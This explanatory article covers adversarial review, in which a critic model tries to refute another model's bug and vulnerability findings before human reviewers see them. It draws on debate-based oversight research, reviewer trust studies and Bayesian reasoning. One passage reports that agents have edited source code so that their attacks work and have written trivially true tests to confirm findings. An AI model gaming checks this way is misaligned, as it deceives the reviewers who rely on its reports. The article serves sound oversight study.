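# Showing human reviewers an adversarial model's counterarguments beside AI findings

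## What a reviewer receives, and why a counterargument might be attached

In adversarial review of AI findings, one AI system checks another's output before a person acts on it. The first model examines material such as a program or a manuscript and reports specific claims, called findings. A second model, the critic, has instructions to argue that each finding is wrong, and each argument it writes is called a counterargument. The system drops the findings that the critic refutes and sends the surviving findings to a reviewer, who decides whether each one is right. The counterarguments to the surviving findings did not refute them, but whoever designs the process still has to decide whether the reviewer should read them.

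Companies already run the first part of this arrangement, in which AI models challenge other models' findings. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a code-review service in which several models look for bugs and, in two of its three tiers, an additional AI reviewer checks what they report. In one case, a model warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled missing products, which gave the service a reason to drop the warning. Microsoft's scanner for security flaws, codenamed MDASH, uses "auditor" agents to report candidate flaws and "debater" agents to argue for and against each one. In *Defense at AI speed* (2026), Microsoft says a finding becomes more credible if the debater can't refute it.

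### An invented example: the double refund

Suppose a shop's software has a function that refunds an order. The function reads the order's row in the database, checks that the status is "paid", sends the money and changes the status to "refunded". A code-review model reports that the function can refund an order twice when two requests for it arrive together, because both can read "paid" before either has written "refunded".

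The critic's counterargument is that the database locks the row when the function reads it. A lock makes every other request for that row wait. If so, the second request waits until the first has finished, then reads "refunded" and stops, so nobody gets paid twice.

The objection is sensible and half right, since the database does lock the row. But the first model's reply cites the line where the function releases the lock, which comes right after the status check and before the write. Request A locks the row, reads "paid" and releases the lock. Request B, which has been waiting, then locks the row and also reads "paid", so both requests send the money. The critic offers no rebuttal, and the finding stands.

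### Three displays, one hope and two fears

The reviewer of the refund function could receive any of the following:

1. The finding alone. The reviewer reads that simultaneous requests can trigger two payments. Thinking of the lock, looking for it and noticing where it ends are all left to the reviewer.
2. The finding with the counterargument. The reviewer now knows that the lock matters, but has to work out whether the objection holds.
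3. The finding with the counterargument and the reply. The dispute has shrunk to one question of fact, whether the release comes before the write, and a few lines of code settle it.

A counterargument is meant to show reviewers the weak point of a finding so that they trust the finding as much as it deserves. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company's programme for finding security flaws, reports that human experts had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious and confirmed 1,587, a precision of 90.6%. In GitHub's tests of the Copilot tier with three reviewers and a checker, precision was 75%.

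Precision describes a set of findings as a whole, so it helps little in judging any one of them. A reviewer given 100 findings at 75% precision can expect about 25 to be false but doesn't know which. Accepting all 100 would mean accepting those 25 false findings, an error called over-reliance. A reviewer who instead rejected all 100 would reject about 75 correct findings, which is under-reliance.

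Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A reviewer who feels 80% sure about each of fifty findings is well calibrated if about forty of them are true. Models can be calibrated too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a model judge each of 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy up to 50 times, and used the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority as its confidence. The model was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. People working without help were right on 71.3% of those sentences. A confidence figure like this helps people decide which judgments to check more carefully. The hope is that counterarguments will make a reviewer's own confidence useful in the same way.

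One fear is that the counterargument will push the reviewer towards rejecting the finding through anchoring, the influence of a view seen early on a later judgement. A busy programmer might read a confident paragraph about row locks, open the code, see a lock, and wrongly close the finding as a false alarm. The mistake is harder to notice because the programmer did check something. It seems most likely when the reply to the counterargument is missing.

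The opposite fear is that the attachment will falsely reassure reviewers. Saying that a finding "survived" suggests that it passed a test, but the difficulty of that test depends on the critic. A critic model that is weak on databases will fail to refute many false findings about them. Microsoft's inference from a failed refutation is sound only to the extent that its debaters usually refute false findings. The same attachment could therefore cause under-reliance in one reviewer and over-reliance in another, and an average over both might show no effect.

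There is some reason for the second fear. When Jain and colleagues showed people their model's explanation, confidence and verdict, people over-relied on the model. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence trusted it more appropriately. But the explanation supported the model's own verdict, and no second model argued against it. Nobody appears to have tested directly how reviewers judge the same surviving findings with and without the failed refutation. The available evidence comes from similar setups and applies only partly to this one.

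### From debate to model-written critiques

The idea comes from the AI safety problem of how people can supervise a system whose work is too difficult for them to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) started from the observation that a second system could point out flaws the person would miss. But an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, so something then has to point out that mistake, and so on. The refund dispute follows this pattern, with a finding that alleges a flaw in the code, a counterargument that alleges a flaw in the finding, and a reply that points out a flaw in the counterargument.

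"AI safety via debate" proposed a zero-sum game in which two models take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its three authors, then at OpenAI, said that only experiments could settle whether this holds in each setting.

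The paper's example is a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would choose Alaska for a bad reason. So Irving and colleagues wanted the exchange to continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner. This counts against showing a reviewer the counterargument without the reply, because the reviewer would see an objection but not the answer to it.

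They also put the argument in terms of computational complexity. Write $H(q, x)$ for the judge's yes-or-no verdict on a question $q$ after hearing a statement $x$. With a single speaker, the answer is yes if

$$\exists x \; H(q, x),$$

that is, if there is some statement that convinces the judge. With an opponent the condition becomes

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y),$$

so there must be a statement that still convinces the judge whatever the opponent says in return. Every further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, a judge capable only of fast checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That class is thought to be far larger than what the judge could handle alone.

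The "for all $y$" condition is hard to meet in everyday review, because a real critic produces only one objection or a handful. A finding that survives those might still fail against another, so its survival can falsely reassure a reviewer. The critic's role also differs from a debater's. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose which answer to defend, and both could choose the same one, whereas a critic instructed to attack must object even to true findings.

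Four years later, another OpenAI team tried a simpler form of help with real readers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of short summaries. They asked paid labellers to find as many faults as they could, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques on the screen. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

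Labellers also became harsher when they saw critiques. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The planted flaws suggest that at least some of this severity was deserved. But the researchers set up the model to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, and used a separate score to estimate whether each critique was good. A critic that attacks every finding will likewise produce counterarguments to correct ones.

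The labellers, however, saw objections that nobody had tried to answer, while the reviewer of the refund function sees an objection that the finding has supposedly survived. People may not treat the two kinds of objection alike.

In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who was working on debate at New York University and Anthropic, said the hope in having an opponent is that any claim the judge might rely on "is going to get called out and criticized", which makes the judge less likely to miss something important. When asked why he did not copy peer review, where reviewers need not argue for something they disbelieve, Bowman compared the situation to a criminal trial, in which everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. He also worried that human judges might have blind spots that practice cannot remove.

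### Reviewers' time in 2026

The number of findings has turned this from a research question into a practical one. OpenSSL, which maintains an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, received about nine reports and enquiries a month at its security address in 2025. By autumn 2026, the number was as high as 70, according to a first-hand account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The others were not all false, since a report can be correct but have little practical effect, and someone had to read and answer each one.

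The companies searching for vulnerabilities have run into the same limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

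Checking an AI finding costs far more than producing it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that assessing a single report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. He also quotes a calculation by the firm Contrast Security about a scan of one large business application, which cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Allowing half an hour of an engineer's time for each finding, the firm put the cost of review at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

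Some projects have temporarily stopped accepting reports. The curl project ended its bounty for security reports in early 2026 and then, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, stopped accepting them in July, until 3 August, so that its maintainers could rest. Google suspended new submissions to its open-source reward programme from 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

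Junk reports are no longer the only problem. By April 2026, in Stenberg's words, curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports", a change described in Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). Instead, it was getting a growing number of competent reports, which can still be wrong about whether a vulnerability exists. Of 34 Anthropic reports that Stenberg had examined by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits, which checks AI findings for open-source projects, makes the same complaint about "plausible-sounding false positives". A reader can dismiss a report that cites a nonexistent function more quickly than one like the double refund report.

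Filtering findings before a reviewer sees them helps a great deal, but it takes skilled manual work. In a pilot on six open-source projects, MDASH produced 9,791 potential problems, and GitHub and Microsoft sent 99 to maintainers after removing duplicates, sorting and checking. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, present these as the kind of report that maintainers want, and the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems by 15 November. Seven researchers had spent about two days per project on manual checks, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar process, in which judging agents discard weak candidates and engineers confirm every remaining issue by hand, but few volunteer projects have enough engineers to do this.

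An attached counterargument could save a reviewer time or waste it. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects in the pilot, used to need between 30 minutes and an hour just to read and understand a security report, and a counterargument makes the report longer. But according to the OpenSSL account, a false report can take more expert attention than a true one, because showing that something cannot be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can. A critic attempts that harder task on every finding. A good counterargument, as with the row lock, starts the reviewer at the right line of code, while a bad one adds a second text to check.

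## How a critic tests findings and what record it leaves

Before a finding reaches a reviewer, a model produces it, a critic attacks it and, where possible, the system runs a test. The builder's choices at each step determine how useful a counterargument is to the reviewer.

Three accounts describe the procedure in detail. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains how the internet infrastructure company searches 128 of its own code repositories for security flaws. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, reports on a 31-day campaign that one person ran against seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for faults that make the scoring programs in AI benchmarks pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones.

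### Producing the candidates

Each of Cloudflare's "Hunter" agents looks for one class of attack. The company tunes them to over-report, because several small weaknesses can combine into a serious attack. Before filing a finding, a Hunter must identify the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses. This excludes empty findings, such as a report that someone with write access to a database can write to it. Agarwal's hunting agents must also include a reason each candidate might not be exploitable, so the first objection comes from the same model as the claim.

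The next filter, at Cloudflare, uses ordinary code instead of a model to check that the files and paths cited in a finding exist. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on 723 findings from an audit of 82 scoring programs, totaling about 43,000 lines of code, and 715 of the findings cited real code. Invented references were therefore rare, so the critic was left to catch harder mistakes about what real code does and whether it matters.

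### Whether the critic may add findings

Cloudflare's critic can only try to disprove the findings it receives and can't file its own. An experiment on AI review suggests why that restriction makes sense. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song asked a model to find errors in a piece of work, then asked it for more. The average number of findings rose 63%, from 9.3 to 15.2, but the number of true ones rose only 15%, from 2.64 to 3.03. According to Song, the model had already found the easy errors and began to speculate when asked for more.

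The restriction can also cause real bugs to be missed. Agarwal used a model from another family to check work on libfuse, a file-system library, and it found three bugs that the first family's agents had missed. One compromise is to send a critic's discoveries back to the start of the queue, where a critic tests them like any other candidate.

### What the critic sees

A critic can receive the claim alone or the claim with the first model's reasoning. In the first round of Agarwal's procedure, two critics see only the claim while another agent argues in its favour. In the second round, one critic sees the full case, one sees only the claim, and a third, from a stronger model tier, sees a selective summary. The critic in the audit by Zhang and colleagues saw only the finding and the source code.

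Agarwal withholds the reasoning from the critic to prevent anchoring, and one case from the campaign supports this. Three agents working on wolfSSL, an encryption library, read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A critic from the stronger tier, which started without their conclusions, caught the mistake.

The controlled evidence is weaker. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors across 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and had a model review them under four conditions. The study scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision with the share of planted errors found and is 100% for a perfect review.

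| What the reviewing model could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original instructions, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and a first review, for a second review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows held up across repeated runs. Agarwal cites an earlier version of the experiment as evidence that a fresh session beats a single review in the original session. Song has since found that this advantage came from the first of three runs. The experiment also measured how well a model finds errors, which is a different task from refuting someone else's findings.

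The material the critic sees also affects what the reviewer will read. In the double-refund example from the previous section, a critic that sees only the claim will probably bring up the row lock, and the first model then has to answer. A critic that also sees the reasoning, including the line where the lock ends, has no reason to mention the lock and must find another objection. That objection may be harder to answer, but the record will then leave out the doubt the reviewer is most likely to have. It helps to state in the record whether the critic saw the reasoning.

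### Which model should be the critic

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, ranging from mathematics and logic to general knowledge. One model solved a problem and another judged whether the solution was correct. They measured the judge's usefulness as

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision of the accepted answers} - \text{accuracy of the solver}.$$

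If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family.

Cloudflare uses one model to look for flaws and first try to disprove them, then a completely different model to judge those that survive. Agarwal also uses a model from the other family last. That model made only about five rejections, roughly 3% of the total, but each of those findings had survived every earlier critic. Anthropic keeps the check within one model family. *Claude Security*, the page for its code scanner, describes an "adversarial verification" of every finding before the customer's team sees it. Anthropic says elsewhere that Claude re-examines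 each result to prove or disprove it, filters out false positives, and assigns a severity and a confidence.

A critic from another family still shares many of the first model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A more accurate critic therefore makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more likely to match the first model's.

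A comparison published in November 2026 might seem to contradict this. The security firm Echo had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai search the same three software packages for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported that only one of the 121 distinct issues was flagged by all three models, while 20 were flagged by two models and 100 by just one.

But the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether models give the same wrong answer to a fixed question, while Echo compared which issues models find in an open-ended search. Each of Echo's models also ran only once. Cloudflare found that a single run of its original audit prompt caught about half the bugs that several runs would catch, so some of the difference between Echo's models may be variation from run to run. Echo's result is a good reason to search with several models, but it doesn't show how often one model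 would wrongly accept another's false finding.

### Who has to prove the case

The critic's instructions also have to settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, any doubt counted as a refutation. The critic could reject a finding for any of these reasons:

- it misread the code
- nobody could reach the code in question
- another check would intervene first
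- the behaviour was intended
- the finding contained invented numbers
- it overstated the severity

Only 158 of the 723 findings survived the critic's review. Of the rejections, 83% were for intended behaviour or overstated severity, and only 4% were for misread code or invented numbers. When the critic rejected a finding, the dispute was usually over whether the code's behaviour was a problem rather than over what the code did.

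Capital One instead placed the burden of proof on the critic. Schmalbach describes the bank's VulnHunter, released in July 2026, in *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings*. Its critic must cite a file and a line to dismiss a finding as false, and must enter a verdict for every candidate so that none is dropped without a record. Agarwal places a burden on both sides, passing a candidate through the first round only if the agent defending it makes a plausible case and no critic refutes it by pointing to the code.

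Each rule causes a different kind of error. Counting doubt against a finding makes the system discard more true findings, while counting it in the finding's favour sends the reviewer more findings that the critic judged doubtful but couldn't disprove.

Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, give the critic a more practical task, which is to play an attacker who has only a browser and no special access. The critic tries several ways to exploit the suspected flaw and records where each attempt fails. This cut 376 findings to 190. The critic often rejected findings because the program cleaned the attacker's input, required a login, or let attackers harm only their own data. A reviewer can check this record step by step. But the result depends on the imagined attacker, so this critic would reject a real flaw that requires access to the server.

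The share of findings that a critic rejects is weak evidence of how good the critic is. Agarwal's critics rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, a figure Agarwal calculated afterwards by fitting seven campaigns with changing methods into one scheme. In the two campaigns that used the finished procedure more uniformly, the critics rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. At Cloudflare, the initial rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%. The company attributes the fall to better background information for its Hunters, but a more lenient critic could also produce it.

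A critic can remove most of the false findings and still leave a list that is mostly false. PentesterLab (2026) describes a team whose bot produced about 80% false findings, and about 60% after the team added an agent to disprove them. Suppose the bot reports 100 findings, 20 of them true, and the critic keeps all 20. At a 60% false rate, 30 false findings also remain, so the critic has removed 50 of the original 80.

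### Running a test

Critics can all make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't necessarily expose it. For example, during Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL, the agents reported that the library leaked information through its responses to certain invalid messages. By Agarwal's count, more than 80 agents endorsed this finding, including all ten assigned to review it. One of those ten was an arbiter from a stronger model tier.

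Then a separate instance with fresh context compiled the library and ran three test cases. Two responses that would have differed if the flaw were real were identical, so the flaw did not exist. Every agent had relied on the same false assumption about how the library handled those messages. Agarwal responded by requiring practical confirmation before anyone reports a finding externally.

Zhang and colleagues tested 70 of their audit's findings by building, for each one, a solution that the scoring program should misjudge if the finding was right. One program, for instance, scored a data-processing task by comparing five totals and never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

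Of the 70 tests, 36 confirmed the finding and two refuted it. One failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution, which should be correct, didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. So 36 of the 38 findings with a clear result were right. That precision may not hold for all 158 survivors, because Zhang and colleagues could test only findings they could turn into a concrete solution.

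Korda and Evron had a model write and run a test for each of their 190 survivors. The results were:

| Result of the test | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 144 |
| Inconclusive | 24 |
| Not reproduced | 13 |
| Error | 8 |
| Blocked | 1 |

Failing to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw isn't real if it depends on timing, as the double refund does. The double refund occurs only when two requests arrive close enough together, and an automatically built test may never time them that way.

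Some findings are never tested. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo's comparison ran automated tests only on findings that the models had rated High or Critical. It tested 55, and 42 passed. One model had found an already known flaw but rated it Medium, so Echo did not test it.

Tests can also give false confirmation. Cloudflare has seen agents edit the source code so that their attack works, and write tests that prove something trivially true. It now requires each test to run against the original code, and it treats a finding without a working test as fake. One of Agarwal's tests on wolfSSL reported a value as leaked by the library when the test itself had computed it. The critic should therefore be able to challenge the test as well as the finding.

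### Passing on the survivors and keeping the rejections

About 12,057 of Cloudflare's 20,799 candidates survived validation. The critic disproved some of the others, while the rest were duplicates, needed a person to reproduce them, or went to a different process. Cloudflare then pooled the survivors with findings from another scanner, for a total of 13,841. It removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 that carried little risk or belonged to a different repository, leaving 7,245 for its engineers. Each finding arrives with a test and a proposed patch, but without the critic's failed objections.

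Sidekick, an AI assistant for the program-analysis tool Binary Ninja, uses a different model as a critic. Binary Ninja's *Analysis that cross-examines itself* describes how the critic challenges each of the assistant's findings and marks it as draft, verified or rejected. The analyst can follow a link to the critic's reasoning. In one example, the finding that a program changes a Windows setting to make itself start automatically is marked as verified, but the critic lists as untested whether this works without administrator rights.

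Counterarguments to rejected findings are worth keeping too. Agarwal's critics unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file too large for an attacker to deliver. Another agent, told to look for other ways to trigger the flaw, found one that needed only a tiny file. A human overrode the rejection, and the flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

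The critics' mistake was a single assumption about the size of the file. The next person can check such an assumption if the record states it, but not if the record contains only the word "rejected". Agarwal suggests automatically assigning an agent to argue for any finding that the critics unanimously reject, but has not tested the idea or measured how many other true findings the critics rejected.

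### Four kinds of record

A finding can survive a counterargument in several ways, and a single label such as "verified" hides the difference. The double-refund example can illustrate each of them:

| Record | What happened to the counterargument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by a test | Someone ran the code and the objection proved wrong | The critic says the lock prevents a second payment, but two simultaneous requests on a test system both pay out |
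| Answered by argument | A reply met the objection, but nobody ran anything | The reply cites the line that releases the lock before the status changes |
| Unresolved | Neither argument nor testing settled the objection | The critic says the live system handles one request at a time, and nobody has checked its settings |
| About severity only | The critic accepts the fault but disputes its importance | The critic says a daily limit on refunds keeps the loss small |

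Each counterargument gets its own label, because one finding can face several. A test on a developer's computer may refute an objection about a lock but leave one about the live system unresolved. A reviewer who sees only that a test confirmed the finding could easily miss the second objection.

Whether a reply rests on a test or on argument can change the overall results considerably. Zhang and colleagues call a finding "confirmed" if a test supported it and "static" if it survived the critic but had no test. Counting only confirmed findings, 27 of the 82 scoring programs were defective. Including static findings raised the number to 62.

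An unresolved counterargument gives the reviewer a specific task if the record explains what is missing. Cloudflare has a separate category, "needs repro", for plausible findings that a person must reproduce before anyone relies on them. The record should also distinguish a test that ran and found nothing from one that couldn't run properly. Korda and Evron label the first "not reproduced", which counts somewhat against the finding, and the second "inconclusive", which is almost no evidence either way.

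Critics often dispute a finding's severity. Agarwal's critics lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases measured. Models also disagree widely about severity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one of Echo's three models rated a flaw in a popular package as Critical and another rated it High, while the third classified it as documented behaviour rather than a bug. Automated validation rated it Low. A reviewer who mistakes an objection about severity for doubt that the fault exists could reject a true finding that the critic accepted.

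## What survival and a counterargument should tell a reader

A reviewer who opens a surviving finding learns that the critic failed to refute it and sees the particular objection the critic wrote. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives how much each of these should change an ideal reader's confidence in the finding.

### What survival is worth

Suppose a model reports 100 findings, 40 of them true, and the critic removes 80% of the false findings and 10% of the true ones.

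| | True | False | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Removed by the critic | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| Surviving | 36 | 12 | 75% |

Survival raises the probability that a finding is true from 40% to 75%. Bayes' rule reaches the same answer by multiplying odds. Before the critic runs, the odds are 40 to 60. A true finding survives 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, so

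$$\frac{40}{60} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 3.$$

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. Statisticians call the multiplier, 4.5 here, the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

The critic in the example rejects 52 of the 100 findings. A critic that rejected 52 at random would leave about 19 true findings and 29 false ones, and the precision would still be 40%. To tell the critic in the example from a random one, a team has to check a sample of findings by hand, including some that the critic rejected.

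"The critic couldn't refute it, so it's true" is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks list as a fallacy. The usual example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some arguments of this form are legitimate and that the textbook ones are merely weak. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, give the example of a railway timetable. It lists every stop, so if Oxford isn't on it, the train doesn't stop there. A critic's search is never that complete, but it comes closer when it covers all the code that handles refunds than when it covers a single function.

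### Two ways to overrate survival

The figure of 75% true among surviving findings already takes survival into account. A reviewer who raises that estimate for a finding because it survived an attack counts the same evidence twice. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 a second time would raise them from 3 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, or from 75% to 93%. A screen that shows the precision in one corner and a "survived adversarial review" badge in another encourages this double counting.

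Language models make a similar mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people after reading either one report or three copies of the same report. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three copies. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. A team that uses a model to summarise evidence for reviewers should therefore check that the summary doesn't present one failed refutation as several confirmations.

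Readers can also overrate survival by crediting it to findings that the critic never properly tested. Research on warning labels suggests that they will. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2019), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false news stories carry a warning, people see the false stories without one as more accurate. MIT News reports that the two experiments involved 6,739 US residents, and that putting "Verified" tags on the true stories removed the effect.

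A finding's survival in adversarial review is evidence that it is true only if the critic tested it. Critics sometimes time out or fail to open a file. Suppose the critic in the example fails to run on a quarter of the findings and the system passes those findings on anyway. The reviewer then receives 37 true findings and 24 false ones, a precision of 61%. The untested findings are still only 40% likely to be true, and the reviewer can't identify them unless the record lists which findings the critic tested.

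### What the counterargument adds

Go back to the 48 survivors that the critic did test. Each has a counterargument, which the reviewer can judge to be strong or weak. Suppose half of the false survivors have a strong one, and a fifth of the true survivors do. (The fractions below are averages over many batches.)

| Counterargument | True | False | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|
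| Strong | 7.2 | 6 | 55% |
| Weak | 28.8 | 6 | 83% |
| All | 36 | 12 | 75% |

A strong counterargument has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and lowers the odds from 3 to 1.2. A weak one has a ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and raises them to 4.8.

Counterarguments help the reader only because half of the false survivors have strong ones, compared with a fifth of the true survivors. If the share were a fifth for both, the group with strong counterarguments would hold 7.2 true findings and 2.4 false ones, so 75% would be true, the same as among all survivors. A forceful paragraph about row locks would then give the reader no reason to change their confidence in the finding.

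Even when a counterargument's strength helps separate true findings from false ones, the 55% and 83% average to 75% when weighted by how often each occurs. An ideal reader who knows the precision therefore becomes more confident in some findings and less confident in others, but their average confidence stays the same. If reviewers' average confidence rises from 75% to 85% when counterarguments appear, the display has falsely reassured them.

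Whether the counterarguments change any decisions depends on the reviewer's acceptance threshold, which is how likely a finding must be to be true before the reviewer accepts it. A reviewer with a 50% threshold will accept all 48 survivors with or without the counterarguments. A reviewer with a 70% threshold would accept all 48 without the counterarguments, including 12 false ones. With the counterarguments, that reviewer accepts about 35, of which 6 are false, and holds back about 13. More than half of those 13 are true, so a strong counterargument is a reason to examine a finding more closely but not enough by itself to reject it.

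The team has to measure the strength of counterarguments among the survivors. Suppose all 52 findings that the critic removed had strong counterarguments. Across the original 100, strong counterarguments then accompanied 90% of the false findings and 28% of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.31. Applying that ratio to a survivor with a strong counterargument would give a 48% chance that the finding is true, instead of the correct 55%. The estimate is too low because the ratio includes objections that already removed other findings.

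### Whether reviewers can do this

People who know exactly how informative a piece of evidence is come fairly close to Bayes' rule. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. Participants inferred too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, with the switch at signals that are right about 64% of the time. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were.

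If readers in the example followed the curve that Augenblick and his co-authors fitted, they would put a surviving finding at 69% instead of 75%. A reader who started from the correct 75% and saw a strong counterargument would put the finding at 57% instead of 55%. These errors are small, but participants in that experiment knew the strength of each signal, and a reviewer usually has no such number for a critic.

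Readers won't necessarily learn from experience how reliable an assistant is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had been right persuaded them in the fifth 95% of the time, and the one that had been wrong did so 61% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

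The percentages won't carry over to reviewers, because the students were talking to an adviser, while a reviewer reads a written objection that has already failed once. But reviewers probably need feedback too, and a maintainer who closes a report as a false alarm may never find out that the report was right. The team therefore has to measure the critic's record and show it to reviewers, who are unlikely to learn it just by using the critic.

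The same experiments bear on whether readers can tell true from false by how strong an argument seems. In the first experiment, the student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the assistant was no more persuasive on it when arguing for the truth (76%) than for a falsehood (82%). In the opening conversations, which concerned questions that students had felt sure about, true answers won more often, by 84% to 57% across the first two experiments. Jones and colleagues had not planned that comparison. The result fits the idea that people need some knowledge of the subject to notice a bad argument. If so, "strong" in the table above will mean little more than "well written" unless the reviewer knows the code.

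Reviewers may also discount a critic they distrust too heavily. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people believed a claim more after a reliable source asserted it and less after an unreliable source did. A reviewer who reacted this way to a critic would count its objection as evidence for the finding. That is correct only if the critic objects more forcefully to true findings than to false ones. If its objections are equally forceful either way, they have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reviewer should ignore them.

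### When a weak objection makes a finding more believable

In the example, a weak counterargument raises the probability from 75% to 83%. Psychologists have found that a weak argument against a claim can make people believe it more, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for bad ones.

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named this the weak evidence effect in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011). Brown University (2011), where they worked, describes one of their questions. Participants estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of US cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read about a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying such a car gave lower estimates than those who did not. Yet other people, shown the tax credit on its own, rated it as evidence for wider adoption.

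The effect also appeared when money was at stake. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment with 98 people a month before the 2010 US elections. Some read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race. All chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Those who had read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble on a Republican win.

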